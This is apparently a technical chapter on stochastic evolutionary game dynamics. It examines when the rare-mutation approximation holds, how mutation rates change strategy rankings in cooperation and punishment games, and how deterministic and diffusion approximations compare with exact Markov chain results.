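In the coordination game, selection removes most mutants quickly. In the coexistence game, selection keeps the population near an even split until one strategy takes over by chance.

Selection intensity matters as much as the type of game. At β = 0.01, the pull towards the even split is so weak that the coexistence game behaves almost like a neutral one. Wu and colleagues note more generally that if βZ stays of order one as the population grows, the condition for coexistence games also becomes 1/(Z ln Z).

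The exponential condition can also be misleading as a numerical threshold. For 100 individuals, it gives the 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ mentioned earlier, whereas the game in the table requires a mutation rate of about 10⁻¹⁴. The average duration grows exponentially with Z, but the exponent depends on β and the payoffs, and is roughly βZ/4 in this game.

### Why 1/(Z ln Z) is not a cutoff

The condition for other games is just as easy to misread. Without payoff differences, the average invasion under pairwise comparison lasts

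$$D=2Z\,H(Z-1),\qquad H(n)=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1n,$$

where H is the harmonic number. This is twice as long as in the Moran process. For 100 individuals, H(99) is 5.18 and D is about 1,035 steps. If individuals cannot pick themselves as role models, D is about 1,025.

A modeller might take 1/(Z ln Z), which is 0.0022 for 100 individuals, as the largest acceptable mutation rate. The exact formula for the neutral distribution shows what happens there:

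| μ | First-order estimate, 1,035μ | Exact probability of a mixed population |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.00005 | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| 0.0001 | 10% | 9.8% |
| 0.001 | 104% | 62% |
| 0.0022 | 225% | 86% |

At μ = 1/(Z ln Z), the population is uniform only 14% of the time, so the condition requires a mutation rate well below this. The term "order" leaves out a constant factor. Keeping the error to 5% requires a rate about 45 times lower, at which a mutant appears once in 20,000 steps, or once in 200 updates per individual.

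Wu and colleagues also give a bound that includes the constant. In the neutral case it is 8Z H(Z − 1)μ, four times the first-order error, so keeping the error within 5% under this bound would require μ to be at most 0.000012. They also mention an older rule, based on simulations and timescale arguments, that μZ² should be much less than one if the game has no stable coexistence. For 100 individuals, this means a rate well below 0.0001, which is closer to what the neutral case requires.

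In Liu and colleagues' exclusion game with β = 2 and early exclusion, a cooperator's invasion of a population of excluders lasts about 1,550 steps on average, while at μ = 0.01 a new mutant appears every 100 steps on average. The assumption that invasions don't overlap therefore fails in the all-excluder population, where the rare-mutation chain spends 73% of its time.

### Keeping some mixed configurations

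When a stable mixture makes the shortcut fail and the population has too many configurations to analyse fully, one can use the hierarchy of approximations that Vasconcelos, Santos and colleagues (2017) developed in *Stochastic dynamics through hierarchically embedded Markov chains*. The reduced chain can include selected mixed configurations as well as the uniform populations, so it can represent games in which several strategies coexist.

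The coexistence game with 100 individuals and β = 1 shows how much one extra state can add. In the rare-mutation chain, the population spends half its time in each uniform state, whatever the mutation rate. We can add the even split as a third state. A lone mutant's strategy reaches it with probability 62%, which we get by stopping the sum in the fixation formula at k = 49 instead of k = 99. From the even split, the population takes about 6.5 × 10¹² steps on average to become uniform again.

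In the long run, the population must enter and leave the mixture equally often. If $p_m$ is the share of time near the mixture and $p_u$ the share in uniform populations, then

$$0.62\,\mu\,p_u=\frac{p_m}{6.5\times10^{12}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{p_m}{p_u}\approx4\times10^{12}\,\mu.$$

At μ = 10⁻⁶, the population spends about four million times as long near the mixture as in uniform states. The three-state chain reproduces this ratio and approaches the ordinary rare-mutation chain as μ falls far below 10⁻¹³.

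The weight of a mixed state covers a range of configurations. In this example, while the population is near the mixture, it has exactly 50 players of each strategy only about 6% of the time. The number of A-players varies around 50 with a standard deviation of about 7, so calculations such as group success should average over that range.

For a game with more strategies, a modeller can check each pair of strategies for mixtures to include. A mixture is a candidate if the gradient of selection points towards it from both sides. To build the reduced chain, the modeller then calculates, for each selected configuration, the probability that each of the others is the next one the population reaches. The modeller also needs the average time these moves take, because the share of time spent in each configuration depends on both how often the population visits it and how long each visit lasts.

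The difficult step is calculating how the population leaves a mixture of two strategies when a third appears. The fixation formula doesn't apply with three strategies present, so the modeller has to solve the chain for those three strategies or estimate the probabilities by simulation. A search through pairs would also miss any stable mixtures of three or more strategies.

### Recent papers and a practical test

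Papers still often assume rare mutation. *Evolution of Coordination* (2025) does so for eight strategies and 100 individuals, for which the full chain would have 26 billion configurations. The paper states that the approximation remains valid for mutation rates above the infinitesimal limit, but how high the rate can be depends on the game.

In that paper, firms choose between a high and a low technology. In one of its two games, firms that refuse prior agreements earn more when they choose different technologies, so the two technologies form a coexistence game. Selection is weak (β = 0.1), and high technology has the advantage over most of the range. With only these two strategies in the population, the average invasion lasts about 1,300 steps, only a quarter longer than without payoff differences. The shortcut is therefore usable for this pair, but keeping the probability of a mixed population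 to 5% still requires a mutation rate of about 0.00004.

Lim studies investors and trustees with 121 combined strategies. A full calculation for 100 individuals would involve about 4 × 10⁶⁴ configurations. Lim lists a mutation rate of 0.001 for the single-population results, although the rate cancels out in the rare-mutation chain. At that rate, a Moran population without payoff differences would contain more than one strategy about 40% of the time.

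Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns*, derive their results for vanishing mutation and weak selection, and check them with simulations at Z = 100 and μ = 0.001. Without payoff differences, a population with two strategies is mixed 62% of the time at that rate. If the multiplier of the public goods game is constant, so is the payoff difference between cooperators and defectors. Under weak selection, the average share of cooperators then differs from one half by

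$$\frac{(Z-1)\,\beta\Delta}{4(1+2\alpha)},\qquad \alpha=\frac{2\mu Z}{1-\mu},$$

where Δ is the payoff of cooperators minus that of defectors. In the rare-mutation limit, α is zero. At μ = 0.001 it is 0.2, and the effect of selection is 29% smaller than in the limit. Cooperators are still more common than defectors under exactly the same condition.

The paper's main result is more sensitive to the limit. Wang and colleagues find that if the multiplier varies with the number of contributors, only its value when everyone in the group contributes affects average cooperation. The other values cancel because the limit gives the payoff difference equal weight in every mixed configuration. At μ = 0.001, an even split has about twice the weight of a configuration with a single mutant, so the other values no longer cancel exactly and have some influence.

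A first test of the shortcut multiplies the intended mutation rate μ by the average invasion time for every pair of strategies. If any result is not well below one, invasions overlap. Each pair should pass separately, rather than as part of a weighted average, because the shares used as weights would come from the chain being tested. Eight strategies form 28 pairs, and the product formula also gives each pair's exact stationary distribution at μ.

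Testing strategies in pairs misses effects that need three strategies, such as excluders protecting cooperators from defectors. With 100 individuals, the full chain for three strategies is small enough that a program can solve all 56 triples of eight strategies at the intended mutation rate and compare each result with the shortcut's. If the two differ for any triple, the shortcut is also unreliable for the full model, unless the strategies in that triple are rare in it.

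The other option is to keep all strategies and reduce the population. With 20 individuals and eight strategies, there are 888,030 configurations, which repeated multiplication can handle. But invasions are shorter in small populations, lasting an average of 142 steps with 20 individuals and 1,035 with 100 when there are no payoff differences. The same mutation rate therefore causes about one-seventh as much overlap, so the shortcut may be accurate enough at Z = 20 but not at Z = 100.

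A fairer comparison raises μ about sevenfold and β fivefold, which keeps βZ and the amount of overlap between neutral invasions roughly the same. Repeating the calculation for several population sizes also shows whether the error grows with Z. If it grows exponentially, there is probably a stable mixture, and the reduced chain should include it.

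## How the mutation rate changes which strategy prevails

The mutation rate μ cancels out of the rare-mutation chain, so that chain's ranking of the strategies doesn't depend on it. In the full chain, a high μ moves the average shares closer to equal and, with three or more strategies, can also change which one is most common.

### Two strategies keep their order

In the population of four that plays the donation game, cooperators average 11% as μ approaches zero and 33% at μ = 0.1. More mutation brings them closer to one half but never above it. Antal and colleagues prove this for a wide class of two-strategy processes. At any mutation rate and any positive selection intensity, A is more common than B on average exactly when

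$$a_{AA}(Z-2)+a_{AB}Z>a_{BA}Z+a_{BB}(Z-2).$$

The proof uses a symmetry between the strategies. If the two sides are equal, A's payoff advantage when j individuals use A is the same as B's advantage when j individuals use B. Swapping the strategies' names then does not change any transition probability, so the stationary distribution is symmetric and each strategy has an average frequency of one half. A higher $a_{AA}$ or $a_{AB}$ makes A more likely to gain individuals and less likely to lose them, which raises A's average frequency above one half.

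This argument holds only if mutation is equally likely in both directions, payoffs add up over pairwise encounters, and the update rule depends on payoffs only through their difference. Pairwise comparison and the Moran process with exponential fitness meet the last condition. A Moran process whose fitness is a constant plus β times the payoff meets it only under weak selection.

When payoffs in a group game are not additive, μ can also change which of two strategies is more common. Suppose cooperators earn more than defectors only when the population is close to evenly split. Under weak selection, cooperators may be less common than defectors in the rare-mutation limit, where every mixed configuration counts equally. A high mutation rate keeps the population near an even split, which favors cooperators.

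### Three or more strategies: one condition for low μ, another for high μ

For d strategies, Antal, Traulsen and colleagues (2008), in *Mutation-selection equilibrium in games with multiple strategies*, define two quantities for each strategy k:

$$L_k=\frac1d\sum_{i}\left(a_{kk}+a_{ki}-a_{ik}-a_{ii}\right),\qquad H_k=\frac1{d^2}\sum_{i,j}\left(a_{kj}-a_{ij}\right).$$

$L_k$ averages the results of k's separate contests with each other strategy. $H_k$ is k's payoff minus the population's average payoff when all strategies are equally common. Strategy k has an average share above 1/d if $L_k>0$ when μ is far below 1/Z, and if $H_k>0$ when μ is far above 1/Z. For any mutation rate, the condition is

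$$L_k+Z\mu H_k>0,$$

and k is more common than j if this sum is larger for k than for j. The average share itself is

$$\bar\rho_k=\frac1d\left[1+\beta Z(1-\mu)\,\frac{L_k+Z\mu H_k}{(1+Z\mu)(2+Z\mu)}\right].$$

These results are for a well-mixed Moran process with fitness 1 + β × payoff, in which a mutant draws its strategy from all d options. The population must be large, and βZ must be much smaller than one.

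The derivation starts from the balance that selection and mutation must reach on average. Mutation reduces the frequency of a strategy that is above 1/d, so a strategy's average frequency can exceed 1/d only if selection increases it on average. Under weak selection, this average effect of selection can be computed from the neutral stationary distribution, using only the probability that two randomly drawn individuals share a strategy and the same probability for three individuals.

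With two strategies, $H_k$ is always half of $L_k$. Both conditions then have the same sign, which is why μ drops out.

With three strategies the two can disagree. In an example from the same paper, loners stay out of a Prisoner's Dilemma and earn nothing:

| | against C | against D | against L | $L_k$ | $H_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator (C) earns | 10 | 1 | 0 | 8/3 | 1 |
| Defector (D) earns | 11 | 2 | 0 | 4/3 | 5/3 |
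| Loner (L) earns | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −8/3 |

Defectors always earn at least as much as cooperators. But when mutation is rare, strategies meet in pairs, and cooperators do much better than defectors at displacing loners, because two cooperators earn 10 together and two defectors only 2. This outweighs their disadvantage against defectors. When mutation is frequent, all three strategies are always present and defectors earn the most. The two sums are equal when 8/3 + Zμ = 4/3 + (5/3)Zμ, which gives Zμ = 2. For 100 individuals and β = 0.001, the formula yields these average shares:

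| μ | Cooperators | Defectors | Loners |
|---|---|---|---|
| → 0 | 37.8% | 35.6% | 26.7% |
| 0.005 | 36.1% | 35.2% | 28.6% |
| 0.02 | 34.6% | 34.6% | 30.8% |
| 0.1 | 33.6% | 33.7% | 32.6% |

Cooperators lead by up to 2.2 percentage points at low μ, but defectors lead by at most 0.15 points above the mutation rate at which the ranking reverses. Reporting only the ranking would leave out this difference in size.

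The switching point also depends on the conventions for mutation and updating. If mutants always change strategy, it falls from 0.02 to 0.013. Under pairwise comparison, where many comparisons end without copying, it is about 0.01, or 0.007 if mutants always change strategy. Antal and colleagues use a version of pairwise comparison in which one of the two individuals always copies the other, so their formula needs no correction for comparisons that end without copying.

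In another of their examples, strategy 1 earns 1, 0 and 13 against strategies 1, 2 and 3, while strategy 2 earns 0, 4.6 and 8, and strategy 3 earns 0, 7 and 9. The replicator equation has only one stable outcome, in which everyone uses strategy 1. Strategy 1 is also the most common when Zμ is below 1.5. Above that, strategy 3 is the most common, although it is the least common at the lowest mutation rates. Simulations with 30 individuals and β = 0.003 agreed closely with the formula.

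There is no equally simple rule for stronger selection. $H_k$ still gives the right answer as μ approaches one, because nearly everyone then chooses a strategy at random. At low μ, the fixation probabilities can produce a different ranking from $L_k$.

### Punishment in a public goods game

*Exploration dynamics in evolutionary games* (Traulsen, Hauert and colleagues, 2009) contains the best-known case of a reversal under strong selection. Groups of five, drawn at random from 100 individuals, play a public goods game in which each contribution is 1 and the participants share three times the total. Punishers contribute and also fine each defector in the group 1, losing 0.3 themselves for each one. In the voluntary version, loners stay out and receive a fixed income of 1, as does a lone participant. An updating individual compares its payoff with that of a random other and copies the other's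 strategy if the other earns more, or with probability 1/2 if they earn the same. With probability μ, it instead picks at random from all available strategies.

As μ approaches zero, the long-run shares are:

| Strategies available | Long-run shares |
|---|---|
| Cooperators, defectors | all defectors |
| Cooperators, defectors, punishers | all defectors |
| Cooperators, defectors, loners | 50% loners, 25% each of the others |
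| All four | 94.4% punishers, 1.9% each of the others |

Because selection is so strong, only the order of the payoffs matters here, not the size of the fine or the multiplier. Punishers cannot persist in the compulsory game. In a population of punishers, a cooperator earns the same as everyone else, so its strategy has a 1 in 100 chance of taking over. Defection then replaces cooperation, and no other strategy can displace it.

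Although loners are rare, the population would stay with defectors without them. Loners displace defectors because a group of defectors earns nothing. A single cooperator or punisher among loners has nobody to play with and earns the same as they do, but once there are two, they earn more, so either strategy takes over with probability one half. Half of these takeovers lead to punishers, who then withstand about 100 invasions by cooperators. In general, punishers have a share of (Z + 2)/(Z + 8), and each of the other strategies has 2/(Z + 8).

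At high mutation rates, cooperators become the most common strategy whether or not loners are available. A defector keeps its contribution of 1 and forgoes a return of 0.6, so it gains 0.4. If punishers make up a share x of a large population, the defector also expects fines of 4x, so defecting yields less than cooperating once more than 10% of the population are punishers. With three strategies, mutation alone keeps each at an average share of at least μ/3, which reaches 10% at μ = 0.3. Cooperators do best because punishers limit the number of defectors and give up some of their own payoff to do so.

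At μ = 0.5, the equations for a large population have one stable mixture. Cooperators earn the most in it, so they lose members only by mutation, and their share x satisfies

$$(1-\mu)\,x(1-x)+\mu\left(\tfrac13-x\right)=0.$$

This gives 58% cooperators, and similar equations give 24% punishers and 18% defectors. Without punishers, there would be 29% cooperators at the same mutation rate. Random choice would produce 33% cooperators with three strategies and 50% with two, so adding punishers makes selection favour cooperators instead of opposing them.

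Around μ = 0.2, Traulsen and colleagues find two stable mixtures, one near full cooperation and one near full defection, and the population can move between them by chance. The average share of each strategy therefore describes neither mixture. The full stationary distribution would show how much time the population spends near each one.

The result depends on the size of the fine. If the fine were 0.4 instead of 1, defection would be advantageous until punishers made up 25% of the population. At μ = 0.5, they would make up less than that, and defection would be the most common strategy.

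Which strategy prevails also depends on which strategies mutation can introduce. In *Punishment does not promote cooperation under exploration dynamics*, Hauser, Nowak and Rand allow players to punish cooperators (anti-social punishment), and the benefit for cooperation disappears. Random switching then introduces punishers of cooperators as well as punishers of defectors. Rand and Nowak report a similar failure in the voluntary game, where selection favours anti-social punishment. This is a serious objection to models that leave out anti-social punishers, because leaving them out assumes part of the conclusion.

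Where players interact only with neighbours, frequent mutation can have the opposite effect. *Defector-accelerated cooperativeness and punishment in public goods games with mutations* (2010) finds that frequent mutation mixes the strategies so thoroughly that defectors spread, while a small mutation rate gives nearly the same result as no mutation.

### How often people switch at random

Mutation rates of 0.2 or more would be unrealistically high for genes, but Traulsen and colleagues defend them for people, partly by observing that about 20% of players cooperate in compulsory public goods experiments without punishment, although defecting pays more. In their two-strategy model, a rate of about 0.35 would produce that much cooperation. But this explanation attributes all cooperation to random choice, which is a poor starting point for a theory of why people cooperate.

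*Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues, 2010) gives a more direct estimate. In the experiment, 400 students played in 25 groups of 16, each arranged on a four-by-four grid whose opposite edges were joined. In each of 25 rounds, every player chose whether to cooperate or defect, and the same choice applied to a Prisoner's Dilemma with each of their four neighbours. Two cooperators earned 0.30 euros each, and two defectors earned 0.10 each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned 0.40 and the cooperator earned nothing. After each round, players saw their neighbours' actions and earnings. Players in fifteen groups kept the same neighbours throughout, and those in the other ten had new neighbours every round.

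Random switching is clearest among players whose four neighbours all made the same choice as they did, because these players had no different choice to copy. In the groups with fixed neighbours, cooperators in this position switched to defection 28% of the time (based on only 45 decisions), and defectors switched to cooperation 25% of the time (based on 1,400).

Another measure compares every decision with the rule of copying the best-earning player in the neighbourhood. At the start, 38% of decisions did not fit the rule, and this share fell by about 4% per round, to roughly 15% by the end. A random choice between two actions would fit the rule half the time, so a 38% share of decisions that don't fit corresponds to choosing at random 76% of the time.

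One experiment thus gives quite different values of μ, depending on the definition:

| Measure | Mutants always switch | Mutants draw from both actions |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours all acting alike | 0.25–0.28 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Misfits with copying the best, first round | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| Misfits with copying the best, last round | 0.15 | 0.30 |

All of these are far above the rates that most models assume. In the exclusion game, for instance, μ was 0.01 or less.

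Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the same data in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* and raised doubts about both parts of the model. The rate of switching among neighbours using the same strategy was not constant. In their fits, it starts at 45% to 49% and falls by about 5% per round, to around 14% in the last round. The 25% for defectors is therefore an average of a falling rate.

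Imitation was also weaker than it looked. About 75% of actions matched the best-earning neighbour's, but that neighbour was nearly always a defector, so anyone who defected for any reason appeared to be imitating. When Grujić and colleagues reshuffled the neighbourhoods 10,000 times to remove any real imitation, the match was only slightly worse, though the difference was statistically significant. In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, which used a larger grid, over 70% of actions looked like imitation, but the same test found no significant difference.

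In *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, Grujić and Lenaerts (2020) tested imitation by showing 80 participants their neighbours' actions and earnings and another 64 only the actions. Cooperation fell from about 50% to about 30% in both treatments. But the gap between a player's earnings and the neighbours' affected switching more than twice as strongly when players could see it, which supports the idea behind the pairwise comparison rule. In the fitted model, players also changed their action about 29% of the time when there was no gap. Grujić and Lenaerts caution that seeing a large gap may simply provoke an emotional reaction.

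### Exploration, error and everything else

Much of the switching in these experiments may be a response to payoffs or to what others do, which μ is not meant to cover. A cooperator with four cooperating neighbours can raise its earnings from 1.20 to 1.60 euros by defecting if the neighbours don't change, so the switch may be calculated. A defector with four defecting neighbours loses 0.40 euros by cooperating, and may do so to find out whether the neighbours will follow, or by mistake.

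We cannot tell these motives apart from the records of actions alone, but how the actions changed over time offers some evidence. Players should explore less as they learn, whereas there is less reason to expect slips of attention to become rarer. The decline over 25 rounds therefore suggests that a good part of the early switching was exploration. Grujić and Lenaerts found that behaviour became less variable over 50 rounds only among players who saw their neighbours' earnings. This also suggests exploration, since those players had more information to learn from.

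Some of the remaining behaviour follows a rule that the imitation model lacks. In the data from the 400 students, people who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again the more of their neighbours had done so, while people who had just defected were not, and if anything became less likely to cooperate. Researchers call this moody conditional cooperation. In a model that ignores a player's own last action, such behaviour has to be counted as mutation. *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014) reports that, of the update rules it compares, only reinforcement learning reproduces all the experimental results, with or without added mutation.

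The mutation rate μ can include errors and undirected exploration. Conditional behaviour is better modelled as a separate strategy because, unlike random switching, it responds to the state of the population. This makes the experimental figures closer to an upper limit for μ than to an estimate. They also come from students who were new to the game.

### Reporting a sweep over μ

Nobody knows the true μ for most applications, so a single value is hard to defend. Researchers can instead solve the model for many values and show how the result changes. Traulsen and colleagues plot each strategy's average share for μ from 0.0001 to 1 on a logarithmic scale, so low and high mutation rates get equal space on the axis.

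The ends of such a plot are known in advance. On the left, the curves should level off at the shares from the rare-mutation chain, and if they are still sloping, the sweep does not reach low enough. On the right, if mutants draw from all strategies, every share must reach 1/d at μ = 1. Shading the region below μ/d, as the 2009 paper does, also helps, because mutation alone keeps every strategy above that line. If μ = 0.8 and d = 4, for example, mutation guarantees every strategy a 20% share, so a share of that size means little.

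The most useful numbers to report are the values of μ at which the leading strategy changes and the size of the lead on either side. They should be reported with the mutation convention, the update rule, Z and β, since each can change these numbers. Repeating the sweep for a second population size shows how the switching point depends on Z. In the weak-selection example with loners, the switch occurs at Zμ = 2, so a population ten times as large switches at a tenth of the mutation rate. In the punishment game, the switching point depends on the share of punishers that mutation maintains, which hardly changes with Z in large populations.

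Where the distribution may have several peaks, as in the punishment game near μ = 0.2, average shares should be accompanied by a plot of the full distribution. Two or three values of μ are enough, including one close to each switch in the prevailing strategy. If the curves come from simulation, the runs should be longest near a switch, because the strategies' shares are almost equal there.

If the same strategy leads at every mutation rate μ in a sweep, a modeller can say it prevails without knowing μ. Otherwise the claim has to be conditional on μ, and the reader needs to see where plausible values fall. In the punishment game, the rates measured among like-minded neighbours are about 0.5 when mutants draw from both actions, and cooperators lead at those rates. The rates from the last rounds are about 0.3, much closer to the value at which the leading strategy changes. Averaging the results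 over all values of μ would hide this dependence on μ, and the average would depend on how the modeller spaced the values.

The mutation rate may also change while the process runs. *Stable leaders pave the way for cooperation under time-dependent exploration rates* argues that rates that vary, for example after an external shock, are more realistic than a constant rate. Selection can also act on the exploration rate. In the two-player, two-action games of *Social Learning and the Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff* (2023), exploration rates often evolve downwards, even where more exploration would benefit the population.

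If μ changes slowly compared with how fast the influence of the starting point fades, the stationary distribution for the current μ still describes the population well. For 16 individuals who always switch when they mutate, with μ = 0.25 and no payoff differences, this influence shrinks by about 40% every 16 updates, while exploration in the experiment fell by only 4% or 5% per round. At μ = 0.001 the influence would shrink by only 0.2% every 16 updates, so the modeller would have to apply the master equation step by step with the changing rate.

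## Comparing the full distribution with deterministic and diffusion approximations

Applying the master equation step by step is practical only if a program can list all the configurations. With three strategies, a population of 12,000 has 72 million configurations. A deterministic equation describes this population with two variables, and adding a noise term recovers some of the effects of chance. Both approximations improve as the population size Z grows, but neither can reproduce some features of the full distribution, however large Z is.

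### From expected change to a differential equation

Let x = i/Z be the share of A-players. In one step, this share rises by 1/Z with probability T⁺ and falls by 1/Z with probability T⁻. If we count time in units of Z steps, so that each individual updates once per unit on average, the expected rate of change is

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=g(x)=T^+(x)-T^-(x).$$

The right-hand side is the gradient of selection. Each time unit contains Z steps of size 1/Z, and their random parts mostly cancel, leaving a deviation of order 1/√Z. The effect of mutation does not shrink as Z grows, because μ is a probability per update and every individual keeps updating.

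Two results in *Stochastic Imitative Game Dynamics with Committed Agents* (Sandholm, 2012) justify the equation. Over any fixed period, a large enough population very probably stays close to the equation's solution. In the long run, with two strategies and μ fixed, the stationary distribution of a large population concentrates near rest points, where g(x) = 0.

For the pairwise comparison rule with d strategies and mutants that always switch, the equation is

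$$\frac{dx_U}{dt}=(1-\mu)\,x_U\sum_V x_V\tanh\!\left(\frac{\beta(f_U-f_V)}{2}\right)+\mu\,\frac{1-d\,x_U}{d-1}.$$

The hyperbolic tangent is the probability that a V-player copies a U-player minus the probability of the reverse. For small β it is close to β(f_U − f_V)/2, and the first term becomes a constant times $x_U(f_U-\bar f)$, where $\bar f$ is the average payoff. The result is the replicator equation plus a mutation term that pulls every share towards 1/d.

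The replicator-mutator equation builds mutation into reproduction instead:

$$\frac{dx_U}{dt}=\sum_V x_V f_V\,q_{VU}-x_U\bar f,$$

where $q_{VU}$ is the probability that a V-parent has a U-child. Traulsen and colleagues derive this equation from the Moran process, except that the right-hand side comes out divided by average fitness. The division changes the speed of evolution but not the rest points. They also point out that, for general mutation probabilities, no update rule based only on payoff differences leads to the standard form. In that form the flow of mutants is proportional to fitness itself, so a bonus for everyone would increase it.

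A modeller should derive the deterministic equation from the update rule in use, because the rule affects the predicted share of cooperators. In the donation game with four players, a cooperator copies a defector with probability 2/3, a defector copies a cooperator with probability 1/3, and μ is 0.1. The equation for pairwise comparison then settles at 23% cooperators. For a Moran process with the same μ, in which defectors are twice as fit as cooperators, the equation settles at 18%. Selection is stronger relative to mutation in the Moran process because, unlike pairwise comparison, it has no comparisons that end without copying.

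### Why the equation is wrong for four players

For the donation game's rates, the equation is

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-0.3\,x(1-x)+0.1\,(1-2x).$$

The right-hand side is zero at $x^*=(5-\sqrt{13})/6\approx 0.232$, but the exact average in the population of four is 0.330.

The whole difference comes from variation around the average. In the stationary distribution the expected change must be zero, so the average of the right-hand side over all configurations is zero. If m is the average share of cooperators and v its variance, x(1 − x) has an average of m(1 − m) − v. This gives

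$$-0.3\,\big[m(1-m)-v\big]+0.1\,(1-2m)=0.$$

The deterministic equation leaves out v. Selection acts only when both strategies are present, and a population of four spends 45% of its time in uniform configurations. The average of x(1 − x) is 0.113, about half the 0.221 it would be if the population always had the average mix. Selection against cooperators is therefore about half as effective as it would be with that constant mix, while mutation is just as strong.

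The product formula shows how quickly the gap closes. The table uses the same two copying probabilities and the same μ for all three population sizes. Keeping the copying probabilities fixed in the donation game would require adjusting β, because a defector's payoff advantage shrinks slightly as Z grows.

| Z | Exact average share | Excess over 0.2324 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.3299 | 0.0975 | 0.33 |
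| 20 | 0.2488 | 0.0164 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.2355 | 0.0031 | 0.06 |

With 100 individuals, the equation gives the average to within a third of a percentage point, but it does not describe the variation around that average. The standard deviation is 0.06, so shares of 17% and 30% are both common.

### Adding noise

To describe the spread, we can approximate the master equation by a differential equation for a probability density ρ(x, t). One step of the master equation changes the density by

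$$T^+\!\left(x-\tfrac1Z\right)\rho\!\left(x-\tfrac1Z\right)+T^-\!\left(x+\tfrac1Z\right)\rho\!\left(x+\tfrac1Z\right)-\left[T^+(x)+T^-(x)\right]\rho(x).$$

Now replace each shifted term by its Taylor expansion up to second order, $F(x\pm\tfrac1Z)\approx F\pm\tfrac1Z F'+\tfrac1{2Z^2}F''$. The terms without derivatives cancel. With time again in units of Z steps, the rest is the Fokker-Planck equation,

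$$\frac{\partial\rho}{\partial t}=-\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\big[g(x)\rho\big]+\frac{1}{2Z}\frac{\partial^2}{\partial x^2}\big[s(x)\rho\big],\qquad s=T^++T^-.$$

The first term moves probability in the direction of expected change, and the second spreads it out. An equivalent description follows a single population through a stochastic differential equation,

$$dx=g(x)\,dt+\sqrt{\frac{s(x)}{Z}}\;dW,$$

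where W is Brownian motion. In each short time interval dt, a program adds g dt plus a normal random number with variance s dt/Z. The noise is of order 1/√Z, and without it the equation is the deterministic one.

Close to a stable rest point, g is nearly a straight line with slope g′(x\*), and the stationary distribution is approximately normal with variance

$$v\approx\frac{s(x^*)}{2Z\,|g'(x^*)|}.$$

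In the example, s(x\*) is 0.261 and the slope is −0.361, so the variance is about 0.361/Z. Substituting this variance into the condition for the average share gives an excess of about 0.30/Z, as does a more general formula by DeVille and Galiardi. The estimate is 0.0030 for 100 individuals and 0.015 for 20, both close to the exact values. For four individuals it is 0.075, well below the exact value of 0.0975, because the distribution is then far from normal.

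With more strategies, the same expansion gives a vector of expected changes and a matrix of noise. The noise in two different strategies has covariance

$$b_{UV}=-\frac{T_{U\to V}+T_{V\to U}}{Z},$$

which is negative because a switch that adds a V-player removes a U-player. Under pairwise comparison with the Fermi function, the two copying probabilities add up to one, so payoffs cancel out of the noise. The same noise matrix then works for every game.

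The diffusion approximation can be much faster than simulating individuals. When Traulsen and colleagues studied takeovers in a rock-paper-scissors game with 10,000 individuals and no mutation, simulating individuals took 1,418 hours, while the stochastic differential equations took 49 minutes. The running time of the equations hardly depends on the population size Z, but it grows as the cube of the number of strategies because the program has to decompose the noise matrix at every step. Direct simulation is therefore faster for small populations with many strategies.

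For two strategies there is little reason to use the approximation, because the product formula gives the exact distribution for a population of 10,000 almost instantly. The approximation is more useful with three or more strategies and a population too large to solve the full Markov chain.

### Trouble near the edges

The share x in these equations can be any number, whereas a real population has either no cooperators or at least one. A population without cooperators stays that way for 1/μ steps on average. In the stochastic differential equation, x leaves zero immediately and can come arbitrarily close to zero without reaching it. The normal random numbers can also make x negative, which has no meaning, and the program then needs a rule for correcting it.

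These errors matter when the population is often uniform or lacks one of its strategies. In the same rock-paper-scissors game with mutation and 100 individuals, Traulsen and colleagues found that the approximation agreed very well with simulation when the mutation rate μ was above about 1/Z. As μ fell below that, the approximation's average strategy shares became increasingly wrong. At these low rates, the rare-mutation chain may be a better choice, provided invasions do not overlap.

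The deterministic replicator-mutator equation fails in the same range. For one Prisoner's Dilemma with μ = 0.01, it predicts a stable mix with 14% cooperators at any population size. Traulsen and colleagues found that the stationary distribution peaks there for 10,000 individuals, but for 50 individuals the highest peak is at full defection, with a smaller one at full cooperation.

The variance formula can predict this. For that game, it gives a standard deviation of about 1.4/√Z, which is 0.014 for 10,000 individuals and 0.20 for 50. A normal distribution centred on 0.14 with a standard deviation of 0.20 would have much of its mass below zero, so the actual distribution for 50 individuals cannot look normal.

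### Several stable mixes

When a deterministic equation has more than one stable rest point, the starting point decides which one the solution approaches, and the solution then stays there forever. A finite population keeps moving between them. DeVille and Galiardi analyse a Moran process of this kind, in which fitness equals payoff and mutants always switch:

| | against A | against B |
|---|---|---|
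| A earns | 4 | 1 |
| B earns | 3 | 2 |

Each strategy is the best reply to itself, and the two earn the same when both are equally common. For μ below 1/12, the equation has an unstable rest point at one half and two stable ones at

$$x_\pm=\frac12-\mu\pm\frac12\sqrt{1-12\mu+4\mu^2}.$$

At μ = 0.05, A-players make up 13% of one stable mix and 77% of the other. As μ rises, the two mixes move closer together, and above about 0.086 only the even split remains.

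The deterministic equation does not give the share of time in each mix. For that we need the average time T that the population takes to leave one mix and reach the other. With $x_s$ for the mix it leaves and $x_u$ for the unstable point, DeVille and Galiardi's approximation, converted to steps, is

$$T\approx\frac{2\pi Z}{T^+(x_s)\sqrt{\Psi''(x_s)\,|\Psi''(x_u)|}}\;e^{Z[\Psi(x_u)-\Psi(x_s)]},\qquad \Psi(x)=\int_0^x\ln\frac{T^-(y)}{T^+(y)}\,dy.$$

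The function Ψ has a local minimum at each stable mix and a local maximum between them. The difference in the exponent is the height of this maximum above each minimum, which is 0.0182 for the 13% mix and 0.0052 for the 77% mix. With 1,000 individuals, the population leaves the 13% mix after roughly 5 × 10¹² steps and the 77% mix after roughly 15 million, so it spends several hundred thousand times as long at 13% as at 77%. Doubling the population would multiply the time to leave the 13% mix by about 160 million and the time to leave the 77% mix by about 370.

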